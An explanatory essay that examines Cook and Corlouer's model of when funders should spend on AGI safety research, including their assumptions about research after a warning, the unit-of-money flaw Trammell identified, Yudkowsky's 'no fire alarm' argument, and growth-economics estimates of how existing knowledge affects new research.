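# Research after a warning: the effects of money, serial work and existing knowledge

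## Research before and after a warning

A funder of research on how to prevent a future disaster can pay researchers now, or invest the money and spend it after some event shows that the danger is near. That event is the warning, and the time between the warning and the arrival of the danger is the late phase. Waiting makes sense only if the money can still buy useful research in the late phase.

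*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) studies this decision for one danger, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI system with the full range of an educated person's mental abilities. In its model, a single funder controls all the money a community has set aside for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder spends part of it on safety research and part on influence over the companies that develop AI, and the rest earns a return. The funder wants to maximize the probability that AGI turns out well. At some point a "fire alarm" (the paper's term for a warning) may go off. The funder then knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money on last-minute work.

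It can make sense to wait before donating, because money grows and researchers who are close to a danger know more about it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is about when to pause AI development, not when to donate, but its conditions for waiting carry over fairly well. Waiting is worthwhile only when stronger AI models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded. However, knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and if it also makes later research cheaper, money spent before the warning improves the work that follows it.

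Some models of the same choice leave out the late phase. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, donors set their spending once per decade, so the model cannot show what happens in the last few months.

### What Cook and Corlouer claim about the late phase

The claims come from an appendix where Cook and Corlouer choose numbers for their model. First, they expect the amount of research to depend very little on how much money the funder has. Panic and poor coordination could waste effort. The most useful technical work may be possible only in highly secure environments, because of the risk of leaks to competing laboratories. People who believe AGI is near also may not care much about pay.

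Cook and Corlouer also expect the research to be "highly serial", because only a handful of highly skilled researchers, perhaps inside the AI laboratory itself, will have the necessary information and tools, and they will concentrate on the biggest problems. Serial research has steps that must follow one another, so it takes a minimum amount of time however many people join, whereas parallel research can be divided among people working at the same time. Cook and Corlouer's reason doesn't quite establish that the research is serial in this sense. Three researchers with nine problems may take them in turn simply because there are too few researchers. If nine more gained access, the work would go faster, unless each problem needed the answer to the one before.

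Finally, they claim that research done before the warning makes new research easier, because the few people still able to contribute can build on it.

Much of this follows from assuming a particular kind of warning. To guess how long the late phase would last, Cook and Corlouer suppose that the leading laboratory already has an AGI system and is holding it back out of concern for safety. They guess that a less careful laboratory would be half a year behind. Outsiders can't do much in this scenario because the system they would need to study is inside one company. If the warning were instead a public accident three years before AGI, many more people would have relevant tools, and the claims about money and seriality would be weaker.

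The appendix provides little evidence, and its claims are best read as hypotheses needed to run a model. The estimates are Cook's, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook reports having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The appendix also lists reasons money might achieve more in the late phase, including that it will be clearer what AGI looks like, people may work harder, and researchers may have refined a plan beforehand. In a later forum comment, Cook noted that the model allows for higher returns to safety spending after the alarm than before it, which would matter if automated science comes shortly before AGI. He also called the implementation of the alarm "subtly problematic" and said he had not recomputed the results.

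### The terms

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Such an adult can check a phone contract, help a child with fractions and learn an unfamiliar board game in an evening. An AGI would do all of these at least as well, unlike a chess program, which does only one thing of this kind. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several others, partly on the ground that human cognition isn't really general either. The disagreement matters in practice because people who disagree about what AGI is will also disagree about whether it is six months away.

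The research stock (R) is the useful research, skills and tools that a field has at a given time. A restaurant's stock would be its recipes, trained cooks and ovens. For AI safety, Cook and Corlouer include technical knowledge, skilled researchers, and safe AI models that the researchers control and can deploy. They treat all of this as one number, in units based mostly on hours of effort. An expert's hour counts for more than a novice's, and work that is no longer useful drops out. Using a single number keeps the mathematics manageable, but a restaurant with recipes and no cooks could score the same as one with cooks and no recipes. That difference could matter a lot when only a few people can do the work.

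The spending exponent (η) measures how strongly new research per year responds to spending. Doubling the spending multiplies new research by 2 to the power η, so research doubles at η = 1, rises by a factor of 1.23 at η = 0.3, and doesn't change at η = 0. An η between 0 and 1 is like paying people to gather mushrooms in a small wood on a single afternoon. Twice as many pickers bring back more mushrooms, but far fewer than twice as many, because the first pickers go to the best patches.

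Research can yield a lot even when the exponent is low, because the exponent describes how much more a larger sum would yield, not how much a given sum yields. Cook and Corlouer write that returns to research spending will be "very low" in the late phase. They spell out only that the amount of research won't depend much on money, though "very low" could suggest that little research will happen. Their claim would still be true if a few researchers made great progress in six months.

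The stock exponent (α) measures how strongly new research per year responds to the stock of existing research. If the stock doubles and spending stays the same, new research per year is multiplied by 2^α. A positive exponent means that existing research makes new research easier, as knowing Spanish makes it easier to learn Italian. A negative exponent means that it makes new research harder, as in an Easter egg hunt, where the eggs still left are the better-hidden ones. Cook and Corlouer see reasons on both sides for ordinary times and choose zero. They choose a positive value for the late phase.

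Their vocabulary is confusing here. Elsewhere in the article they label research with a negative stock exponent "highly serial" and research with a positive one "highly parallelizable". Yet they expect late-phase research to be highly serial and to have a positive stock exponent, so the labels fail where they are most needed. Whether research is serial is independent of the sign of its stock exponent. For example, a proof may have ten steps that mathematicians can only take in order, and earlier theorems can still shorten each step.

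### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use the phrase for three different facts about research, and someone who mixes them up may think that Cook and Corlouer contradict themselves.

Diminishing returns most commonly means that an extra dollar spent in the same year adds less research than the dollar before it, so the spending exponent, η, is below 1. If η = 0.3 and $1 million buys one unit of research in a year, $2 million buys 1.23 units and $3 million buys 1.39. The second million adds 0.23 of a unit and the third adds only 0.16, although the field's existing knowledge is the same throughout.

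The phrase can also mean that each new finding costs more as the stock of knowledge grows, which corresponds to a negative stock exponent. At α = −0.5, a field with four times the stock produces half as much new research from the same yearly budget. Restoring the old rate would take about ten times the budget if η, the exponent on money, is 0.3.

Finally, the stock may grow by a smaller percentage each year. A stock of 100 that gains 10 units a year grows by 10%, then 9.1%, then 8.3%, even though the work has not become harder. The percentage can fall even when a larger stock raises the yearly gain. At α = 0.3, doubling the stock from 100 to 200 raises the yearly gain from 10 units to 12.3, but the growth rate drops from 10% to about 6%.

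So we can expect, without contradiction, that extra money will add little in the late phase and that existing research will make new research cheaper, because the first expectation is about η and the second is about α. Falling percentage growth is not evidence that a field's earlier findings have stopped being useful.

### What a warning can tell a funder

After Cook and Corlouer's alarm, the date of AGI is fixed and known, and the only remaining decision is how to use the time until then. Funders then have no reason to save money for later, except that there are practical limits on how fast they can spend it.

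Most real warnings would raise the probability that AGI is near without making it certain. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within a year. Then there is a surprising result or an accident of a kind that would occur in 80% of the cases where AGI is that close and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The funder should now put the chance at about 31%. That is a large enough increase to justify spending faster, but there is still about a 69% chance that AGI does not arrive within the year, and in that case a funder who has spent everything will have no money left to respond to the next warning.

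Those cases are the false warnings. A funder can't tell them from true ones until the danger fails to arrive. Cook and Corlouer leave false warnings out of the model. They allow only that a funder might doubt a true warning and therefore spend less of the money.

### Whether an agreed warning will come at all

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no such alarm. MIRI, the AI safety institute where he works, circulated the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which a room filled with smoke while students answered a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded. Yudkowsky thinks people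 act calm because they don't want to look frightened, then take each other's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, in which everyone knows that everyone else knows. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that it lets people leave without embarrassment.

He argues that the signs of AGI will always be as ambiguous as the smoke. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. People outside the leading project know even less. Sceptics can discount any impressive result by saying that the task was easier than people thought, which was partly true of chess when the computer Deep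 Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AI researchers will not notice that their own work has become easy, because laboratories pay them to do whatever is still hard.

A funder who waits for an agreed sign will act too late. If agreement did come, other people would give money too, and the funder's own money would have less effect. Suppose a reserve equals a field's yearly budget. If nobody else reacts, spending it within a year doubles that year's spending and, at η = 0.3, raises output by 23%. If others have already multiplied the budget by ten, the same reserve raises output by 3%. Yudkowsky also reports that, in MIRI's early fundraising, people who planned to donate the following year had quite often put it off by another year when that time came.

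The well-chosen stories of Wright and Fermi show that experts can be badly surprised, but not how often they are. Yudkowsky grants that confident predictions are sometimes possible within a year or two, and that Fermi knew what was coming three months before the first reactor ran. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, disputes the part of the argument about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks people seldom escape dangers through a single moment of common knowledge. In her view, evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and concern rises slowly, probably more slowly than it should. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have an alarm and doubts that people need one to act.

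Even if Yudkowsky is right, much of the question remains. He denies that everyone will agree, whereas Cook and Corlouer need only one funder to know. He also makes an exception for "an actual running AGI", and Cook and Corlouer used the case of a finished system that its makers are holding back to estimate the length of the late phase. People inside one laboratory could have that kind of warning without any public alarm, and a funder would hear of it only if one of them passed it on.

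If the evidence builds up gradually, as Grace expects, the late phase has no clear start. The funder then has to make a series of smaller decisions, each time judging how much an extra dollar would still add and how many more people could usefully join.

Yudkowsky also takes seriously the possibility that almost nothing will be visible outside a secret project until it is over. Money held in reserve for a warning would then buy no research. The researchers inside the project would have whatever knowledge earlier work had produced, and the claim that existing research makes new research easier would matter more than the other two claims.

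## A model with two phases

Cook and Corlouer's model represents the claims about money and existing knowledge with one exponent each. The claim about serial work fits the model less well. Cook and Corlouer model serial research with a negative stock exponent, because each new result costs more in a field held up by a few hard problems, but they chose a positive exponent for the late phase. The model includes money, research and influence but no researchers, and Cook has acknowledged that it leaves out labour. It doesn't distinguish between three people and three hundred, and it sets no minimum duration for any piece of work.

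### How the research stock grows

Before the warning, Cook and Corlouer use this equation:

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR

The left side is the rate at which the research stock (R) changes, in units per year. On the right, x is the funder's research spending, in millions of dollars per year.

The factor x^η turns money into research. With η at 0.3, $1 million a year produces 1 unit a year, $10 million produces 2 and $100 million produces 4, so the best fifth of the spending accounts for about 60% of the new research. Cook and Corlouer guessed this value of η, and suggest that journal citations or votes on a research forum could give a better estimate.

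The factor R^α represents how much existing research helps or hinders new research. At their chosen α of 0, it equals 1, so a new field gets as much research from a given budget as an old one. Their 90% interval for α runs from −1.5 to 1. With a stock of 26 units of existing research, the effect ranges from dividing yearly output by about 130 to multiplying it by 26, so the 0 is more a placeholder than an estimate.

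The last term, λR, covers research that people forget or that stops being relevant. At λ = −0.03, the stock loses 3% a year and would halve in 23 years. To roughly estimate λ, Cook and Corlouer ask how much of today's research on large language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050, and they guess between 1% and 30%. They spread the loss over 38 years, although 2050 was 28 years away when they wrote. Over 28 years, their guess implies a λ between about −0.16 and −0.04, so −0.03 is slightly more optimistic than their range. That value may still be reasonable, since the range applies only if all the field's research is on large language models.

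Suppose a field has a stock of 26 units and spends $45 million a year. It produces 3.14 units in the first year and loses 0.78, so the stock grows by 2.36. If the budget never changed, growth would slow and the stock would level off at about 105 units, where annual losses would equal production.

After the warning the equation is simpler:

dR/dt = y^η · R^α

Here y is the yearly spending in the late phase, which Cook and Corlouer hold constant. They also drop the losses and use new values for both exponents.

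### The values they chose

| | Before the warning | 90% interval | After the warning | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending exponent (η) | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.05 | none given |
| Stock exponent (α) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 | 0.3 | none given |
| Yearly loss or growth of old research (λ) | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 | 0 | fixed by assumption |
| Length of the phase | until the warning | – | half a year | one month to two years |
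| Share of capital the funder can spend | no set limit | – | 10% | 1% to 50% |

These are all quick guesses. The two exponents on which the claims about the late phase depend have no interval, so readers can't tell whether a late η of 0.2 would have surprised Cook.

The funder can spend only 10% of the capital in the late phase because it may doubt the alarm, investments take time to sell, and grants take time to make.

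Cook and Corlouer put the starting capital at $4 billion, with an interval from $1 billion to $15 billion. They added up the fortunes that donors in the effective altruism movement might give away, which came to $32.3 billion, and assumed that roughly 15% would go to AI risk. More than half of the total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt a few weeks after the article appeared. But at η = 0.05, halving the starting capital reduces yearly output in the late phase, after the warning, by only about 3%.

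### Reasons for and against worse returns

The appendix gives four reasons to expect worse returns to spending in the late phase and six to expect better ones. Cook and Corlouer treat them all as reasons for a lower or higher exponent. However, many are about the level of output, meaning how much research a given sum yields, and would still be true if the exponent stayed the same. The last column below shows what each reason would most directly change.

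| Reason | Effect on returns | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Panic and poor coordination waste effort | worse | level of output |
| The most useful technical work needs highly secure environments | worse | response to extra money, because few people can join |
| Laboratories resist outside influence, since more bad actors are targeting them | worse | influence, hardly research |
| People who think AGI is near care less about pay | worse | response to extra money |
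| Unique opportunities arise | better | level, perhaps also response |
| It is clearer what AGI will look like | better | level of output |
| Researchers can carry out a plan they refined earlier | better | level of output |
| Funders can take risks that would have hurt their reputation before | better | mostly influence |
| Some people work harder | better | level of output |
| Some people take AI safety more seriously because AI is so capable | better | influence, perhaps also response |

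Only two of the four reasons for pessimism clearly support the claim that research will depend little on money, though those two are decent. For example, if a laboratory lets only twelve people see its system, a donor can't buy access for a thirteenth. Panic doesn't clearly support the claim, because it could waste half of everybody's effort and doubling a field's budget would still let it do 1.23 times as much.

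Nothing on the list explains why the exponent should fall from 0.3 to 0.05 in particular. The first 1% of a budget produces 25% of what the whole budget would when the exponent is 0.3, and 79% when it is 0.05.

### What half a year would produce

The late-phase equation has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by R^α puts everything about the stock on one side:

R^(−α) · dR/dt = y^η

The right side is constant. Adding up both sides over a late phase of T years, during which the stock grows from R0 to R_end, gives:

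[R_end^(1−α) − R0^(1−α)] / (1−α) = y^η · T

Solving for the final stock:

R_end = [R0^(1−α) + (1−α) · y^η · T]^(1/(1−α))

This works for any α except 1.

To use it, we need the yearly spending on research. Ten per cent of $4,000 million is $400 million. Cook and Corlouer let the user decide how to divide late spending between research and influence, so we assume that half goes to research. The funder then spends $200 million on research over half a year, so y = 400, in millions of dollars a year.

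We also need the stock at the moment of the warning, which Cook and Corlouer estimate from past spending. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, had given about $132 million to research, and they suppose that this was two-thirds of the total. That makes $198 million since 2005. If spending grew by 25% a year, as they guess, it would have risen from about $1 million in 2005 to about $45 million in 2022. With that history, the first equation gives a stock of about 26 units, or about 32 without the losses.

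R0^0.7 is 9.783, and the second term, 0.7 × 400^0.05 × 0.5, is 0.472. Their sum is 10.255, and raising it to the power 1/0.7 gives 27.81. The late phase adds 1.81 units to a stock of 26, or about 7%.

The next table changes one input at a time. In the last two rows, the funder still spends a total of $200 million on research, but over a different length of time.

| Case | New research in the late phase | Compared with the first row |
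|---|---|---|
| $400m a year for half a year, starting from 26 units | 1.81 | – |
| Ten times the money | 2.03 | 12% more |
| $1m a year | 1.34 | 26% less |
| Twice the starting stock | 2.22 | 23% more |
| The same $200m over two years | 6.94 | 3.8 times as much |
| The same $200m over one month | 0.33 | 82% less |

Cutting the budget by 99.75% reduces research by about a quarter. This is the starkest form of Cook and Corlouer's first claim about the late phase, and it follows directly from the choice of 0.05.

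The length of the late phase, T, matters far more than money. The research a fixed sum buys is roughly proportional to T^0.95, so doubling T nearly doubles it. The result varies about twentyfold across Cook and Corlouer's interval for T, which runs from one month to two years, but by only about 15% across their interval for capital. Better evidence about how long a warning would last would therefore improve the estimate most.

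In the row with twice the starting stock, the extra knowledge makes late research 23% more productive, which adds 0.41 units. But the field in that row also has 26 more units before the late phase starts, and it still has them at the end. The gain in late research is less than 2% of the early research itself. Half a year is too short for the higher productivity to add much. So if early research is valuable in this model, it is almost entirely because people can still use it when AGI arrives.

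Dropping the losses has an effect comparable to that of the extra money. At the old rate of 3% a year, a stock of 26 units would lose about 0.39 units in half a year, more than the 0.22 units that ten times the money would add.

### From research to the chance of success

Cook and Corlouer first combine research (R) and influence (I) into preparedness:

preparedness = (0.6 · R^0.3 + 0.4 · I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

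The powers of 0.3 mean that research can partly replace influence, but a field with plenty of one and very little of the other does badly. An S-shaped curve then turns preparedness into a probability of success. Cook and Corlouer set the curve so that AGI arriving in 2022, with no late phase, would have a 10% chance of going well.

Their figures for past spending on influence imply a stock of roughly 7 units. With that value, the 1.81 units of late research raise the probability from 10% to about 11%, and spending ten times as much raises it to about 11.3%. If the field had doubled its research before the warning, the probability would be about 35% without any late research. The size of that increase depends on a guess about how steep the curve is, but a flatter curve would also reduce the benefit of late research.

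### A dollar a year

The formula gives implausible results when the budget is very small. One dollar a year would produce 37% as much late research as $400 million a year, while zero dollars would produce none. This happens because all research in the equation comes from the funder's spending, so when extra money adds little, the formula attributes nearly all the research to the first dollar.

If a few people inside a laboratory do the important work in the late phase, the laboratory probably pays them, and they would do that work whether or not a donor had saved any money. Cook and Corlouer consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research by others, and they suggest adding a separate term for that research. In the example, suppose the laboratory's own staff would produce 1.34 units anyway, as much as the formula gives for $1 million a year, and the donor's money brings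 the total to 1.81. The $200 million would then have bought 0.47 units, and a funder who used the original equation would have overestimated its contribution almost fourfold.

### The unit of money

At the 2022 rate of spending, about $45 million a year, the field would need seven months and $26 million to produce 1.81 units of research. In the late phase, the same research costs $200 million. This comparison depends on counting money in millions of dollars, so it may not show that a funder should spend early.

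Philip Trammell, an economist who has modelled when patient donors should give, objected in comments on the article that in the model, the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the unit of money. That can't be right, because changing the unit doesn't change the amount spent.

To see where the problem comes from, we can leave out the stock term and compare the two phases at the same yearly spending, x. Early output is x^0.3 and late output is x^0.05, so the ratio of late to early output is x^(−0.25), which equals 1 when x is 1. Using a million dollars as the unit therefore assumes, without argument, that a field is equally productive in both phases at $1 million a year. Using a billion moves that point to $1 billion a year. The late phase is less productive above that point and more productive below it.

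In the table, spending is $400 million a year throughout. The third column leaves out the stock term. The last column includes it, with the starting stock recalculated in each unit. That column gives the time the field would have needed in 2022 to match the late phase's output.

| Unit of money | Spending in that unit | Late output divided by early output | Time needed at the 2022 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
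| Dollars | 400,000,000 | 0.007 | 23 days |
| Millions of dollars | 400 | 0.22 | 7 months |
| Billions of dollars | 0.4 | 1.26 | 21 months |

The late phase is almost worthless when money is measured in dollars and better than ordinary times when it is measured in billions of dollars. The rows differ only in the unit.

The model can be used to compare levels of spending within either phase, whatever unit the money is measured in. In the late phase, for example, ten times the money gives about 12% more research, because 10^0.05 is 1.12 whether the spending rises from 0.4 to 4 or from 400 to 4,000. But the model can't be used to compare one phase with the other, which a funder needs to do when deciding whether to save a dollar for the late phase.

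Trammell thought the general approach was largely on the right track for a funder who controls the whole budget (with several funders, he would treat the problem as a game). He also thought the mistakes were large enough to make the model's numerical conclusions unreliable.

### Cook's reply

Cook gave two answers. First, the article's main results assume that nobody spends anything after an alarm, so the faulty comparison doesn't affect them. Second, the model measures money in millions and the starting capital is in the billions, so a smaller exponent at least reduces output, as he intended. It would have increased output if spending had been below one million.

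The first answer is right about the article's main results, which concern how fast to spend before any alarm, but the article also reports how much an alarm would help. If funders can spend 10% of their money over six months, the quantity the model maximizes (the probability of success, with a discount for later dates) is 36% higher than with no alarm. If they can spend 20% over a year, it is 56% higher. Both figures depend on late spending, which goes to influence as well as research, so they also depend on the unit.

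With Cook's second answer, the direction of the effect is settled, but its size still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Spending would also have stayed above one unit if it had been counted in tens of millions, and the ratio of late to early output would then have been 0.40 instead of 0.22.

In a November 2022 follow-up, Cook treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain and drew them at random, but set the returns to spending after the alarm equal to those before it. Using the same exponents in both phases removes the problem with the unit, but also the claim that money will matter less after a warning. In the article, the prospect of an alarm means that a funder should speed up early spending, whereas in the follow-up Cook expected it to mean that they should slow it down.

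*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) later used the model to estimate the value to a funder of better forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In a February 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Cook said he had not recomputed the results, so the late-phase figures from 2022 still rest on the faulty comparison.

### Less research, or research that money can't speed up

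In his reply to Trammell, Cook also proposed repairing the model in a future version by using the same spending exponent in both phases and multiplying late output by a constant, k. Early output would be x^η and late output k · x^η, so the ratio of late to early output would be k at every level of spending, whatever unit spending is measured in. If k is 0.5, money buys half as much research after the warning. If k is 2, it buys twice as much, which might suit a world where automated science arrives shortly before AGI.

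This repair removes the error but contradicts Cook and Corlouer's reason for choosing 0.05. They expected the amount of late research to depend very little on money, and the repair makes it depend on money exactly as much as research before the warning does.

The next table compares the two versions, again without the stock term. The repaired version uses η = 0.3 and k = 0.22, so that both versions give the same output at $400 million a year.

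| Yearly spending | Before the warning | After it, original version | After it, repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| $40m | 3.02 | 1.20 | 0.68 |
| $400m | 6.03 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| $4,000m | 12.04 | 1.51 | 2.69 |

The two versions appear to agree in the third row, but when spending rises from $400 million to $4,000 million, research increases by 12% in the original version and doubles in the repaired one. Starting from $400 million, an extra $1 million buys six times as much additional research in the repaired version as in the original.

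Suppose a dry autumn halves what each of the mushroom pickers from earlier brings home. Sending twice as many pickers still increases the harvest by the usual proportion, as in the repaired equation with k = 0.5. Suppose instead that the owner closes the wood except for one small, rich patch where only two people can work. Those two may fill their baskets faster than ever, but paying ten more people would add nothing. The repaired equation rules out this combination of high output and little response to money.

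The original equation doesn't separate the two facts either, because it uses one number for both. If the late η in the worked example stays at 0.3 instead of falling to 0.05, the late phase produces 8.4 units instead of 1.8. Cook and Corlouer lowered η to express a belief about how much extra money would add, but this also removed nearly four-fifths of the research that the original money would have bought. They gave no separate argument for that loss, and its size depends on the unit.

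A better late-phase equation would keep both numbers. It would measure spending against a reference amount, and the stock against a reference stock:

new research per year = k · E · (x / 400)^η · (R / 26)^α

E is what the field would produce in a year before the warning if it spent $400 million, and 26 is its stock in 2022. Now k sets the level of output and η sets its response to extra money. Using billions instead, with 0.4 in place of 400 and the stock converted in the same way, would not change the ratios.

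The reference stock matters because Cook's repair, as he described it, changes only the spending term. If α still rises from 0 to 0.3 at the warning, the late phase is multiplied by an extra factor of R^0.3. This factor is 2.7 if the model uses units of millions and 1.4 if it uses billions, so a milder form of Trammell's problem would remain.

Given both numbers, a modeller has to estimate whether the field would get more or less done after the warning than before it on the same $400 million a year, and how much more it would get done with ten times as much money. Cook and Corlouer put the gain from ten times the money at 12%. They listed reasons why the field might get more or less done on the same budget, but never chose a number.

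The size of the reserve a funder needs depends on k and η. If k is 3 and η is 0.05, the late phase is three times as productive as ordinary times at $400 million a year, and a funder with only $4 million a year would still get 79% of that research, so a small reserve would be enough. If k is 0.22 and η is 0.3, the late phase is only 22% as productive as ordinary times at $400 million a year, and a funder with $4 million a year would get 25% of that research. The funder would then have to decide whether to save a great deal or to spend the money before the warning comes.

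## How existing research changes the cost of new research

The late-phase equation contains the stock exponent, α, as well as k and η. Cook and Corlouer set α at 0.3 without giving any data for it. Growth economists have been trying to measure almost the same exponent since the 1990s.

### The idea production function

Growth economists explain rising living standards mainly by new ideas, such as better engines, seeds and software. An idea production function says how many new ideas a given research effort yields:

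dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the level of output. The exponent λ measures how strongly the number of researchers affects the output of new ideas, and φ measures how strongly existing ideas affect it. In the simplest version λ is 1, so the output of new ideas is proportional to L times A^φ. Cook and Corlouer's equation has the same form, with money in place of researchers, η in place of λ and α in place of φ.

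In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ is 1. Doubling the stock of knowledge doubles what each researcher produces, so a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate forever. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers in the United States had risen enormously while growth had not sped up. His version of the equation allows φ to be less than 1.

Existing research makes new research easier if φ is above 0 and harder if φ is below 0. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) gives the usual names for these effects, "standing on the shoulders of giants" and "fishing out".

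### Units and percentages

At φ = 0.3, doubling the stock of knowledge raises the number of new units but lowers percentage growth to 0.62 of its previous rate. Research can therefore be getting easier by the first measure and harder by the second.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure research productivity by dividing a technology's percentage growth by the number of researchers working on it. For the whole US economy, they use the growth of total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the labour and capital used to produce it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research, software and similar products by the earnings of highly educated men.

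Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while research productivity fell 41-fold, so growth slowed to a little over half its former rate. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and 6.8% a year for computer chips, and it fell at more than 85% of the firms they examined. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (2020) also concludes that research productivity is falling.

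These results are strong evidence against Romer's φ of 1, at least if twice as many researchers produce twice as much. They don't by themselves show that φ is negative. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement, and research productivity measured that way falls as the stock of knowledge grows at any φ below 1. They suggest that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why exponential growth should be the benchmark.

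Computer chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but they are a clear case of standing on shoulders when output is measured in transistors. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, and a recent doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as one in the early 1970s. Twenty doublings over forty years multiply the number of transistors by about a million, so the recent doubling added about a million times as many transistors to each chip. Each researcher accounted for more than 50,000 times as many transistors as before. If output is proportional to the number of researchers, φ is about 0.8.

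*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that productivity in the US economy as a whole grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. By the end of that period, the yearly gain in productivity was about 2.5 times as large in absolute terms but took nearly 30 times as many researchers, so each researcher added less than a tenth as much. If we again assume that output is proportional to the number of researchers, φ is between −2 and −3.

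The choice of unit can reverse the sign of the exponent φ within a single project. Erdil and colleagues also studied Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. They measured progress by how much less computation the program needed to play equally well. Their estimate implies a φ of 0.52, which means that once the program is twice as efficient, the same amount of testing yields a 44% larger gain in efficiency.

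But chess players measure strength in rating points, and doubling a program's efficiency adds about 99 points however efficient it already is. In rating points, the same amount of testing yields 28% less after the doubling. Both calculations describe the same program, developers and improvements, and only the unit differs. If progress is measured as efficiency raised to the power 0.48, existing research makes no difference to how much the same testing yields.

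Cook and Corlouer's α of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what a unit of research is. Their units are based mostly on hours of effort. If a unit were an hour of expert work, an expert's hour would always yield one unit, and existing research could help only by creating more experts or attracting better people. To say that a few researchers will get further by building on earlier work, we need a unit of usefulness. This could be how far a result moves the field towards a safe AGI, though that is much harder to count than transistors.

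### How much money a larger stock saves

Suppose a field has to produce P units of research a year, and we want to know how much money that takes. The late-phase equation gives P = y^η · R^α, where y is yearly spending and R is the stock. Dividing both sides by R^α and then raising them to the power 1/η gives:

y = P^(1/η) · R^(−α/η)

The money needed for a fixed pace of research is therefore proportional to R^(−α/η). If α and η are both 0.3, doubling the stock halves the cost. If η is instead 0.05, as Cook and Corlouer assume for the late phase, doubling the stock divides the cost by 64.

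Doubling the stock of existing research raises the output of an unchanged budget by only 23%. But money has so little effect at η = 0.05 that a funder would have to spend 64 times as much to get the same increase without the larger stock. Doubling the stock can therefore replace all of that extra spending.

In the worked example, the funder spends $400 million a year and the field starts the late phase with 26 units of existing research. It produces 3.59 new units a year. If it started with 52 units, the same money would yield 4.41 a year. The funder could then cut spending to $6.25 million a year and still get 3.59. This would save almost $394 million a year, but that money would have produced less than a fifth of the 4.41 units.

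Doubling the stock of existing research makes new research cheaper in two senses. At $400 million a year, the average cost of a unit falls from about $112 million to $91 million, or by 19%. The cost of keeping up the old pace falls by 98%. Cook and Corlouer write that existing research "decreases the cost of new research", which could mean either reduction. The 19% figure is the better guide for a funder who plans to spend the whole reserve anyway.

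The 98% figure is more informative about fields that start with less research. A field that started the late phase with 13 units instead of 26 would need $25.6 billion a year to keep up the same pace, far more than any funder in the model has. If money really does have so little effect after a warning, it can't make up for research that nobody did beforehand.

The next table shows the effect of doubling the stock at other values of α. The top and bottom rows use the ends of Cook and Corlouer's 90% interval for ordinary times.

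| Stock exponent (α) | Research from the same money | Money for the same pace, η = 0.3 | Money for the same pace, η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 10% | about a millionth |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 50% | 1.6% |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |
| −0.5 | 0.71 times | 3.2 times | 1,024 times |
| −1.5 | 0.35 times | 32 times | about a billion times |

These ratios don't depend on the unit of money, because each compares two budgets within the same phase. The numbers in the last column aren't literal. A billionfold increase in cost means that money couldn't restore the old pace at all.

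### Why earlier work helps or hinders

Earlier work can save new research time and money in several ways. Most simply, it provides tools. A laboratory that already has a working microscope can start looking at cells immediately. Earlier work also provides solutions that researchers can reuse and shared concepts that let them discuss difficulties much faster. Finally, it leaves people who know how to do the work.

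Cook and Corlouer mention two further effects. As a field matures, researchers may break its large questions into smaller ones that people with ordinary training can answer without knowing the whole subject. A more developed field may also attract more talented people. Both effects would raise output in ordinary times, but they would help less after a warning if only a few people had access to the system that needed to be studied.

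Existing research can also make new research harder, because the easy problems go first. If researchers choose sensibly, they start with questions that promise a lot for little work and leave the rest to their successors. Cook and Corlouer suggest that a better model would let α change as the stock of research grows. That seems right for many fields, because the first tools make it possible to study dozens of questions, and later only the hardest ones remain.

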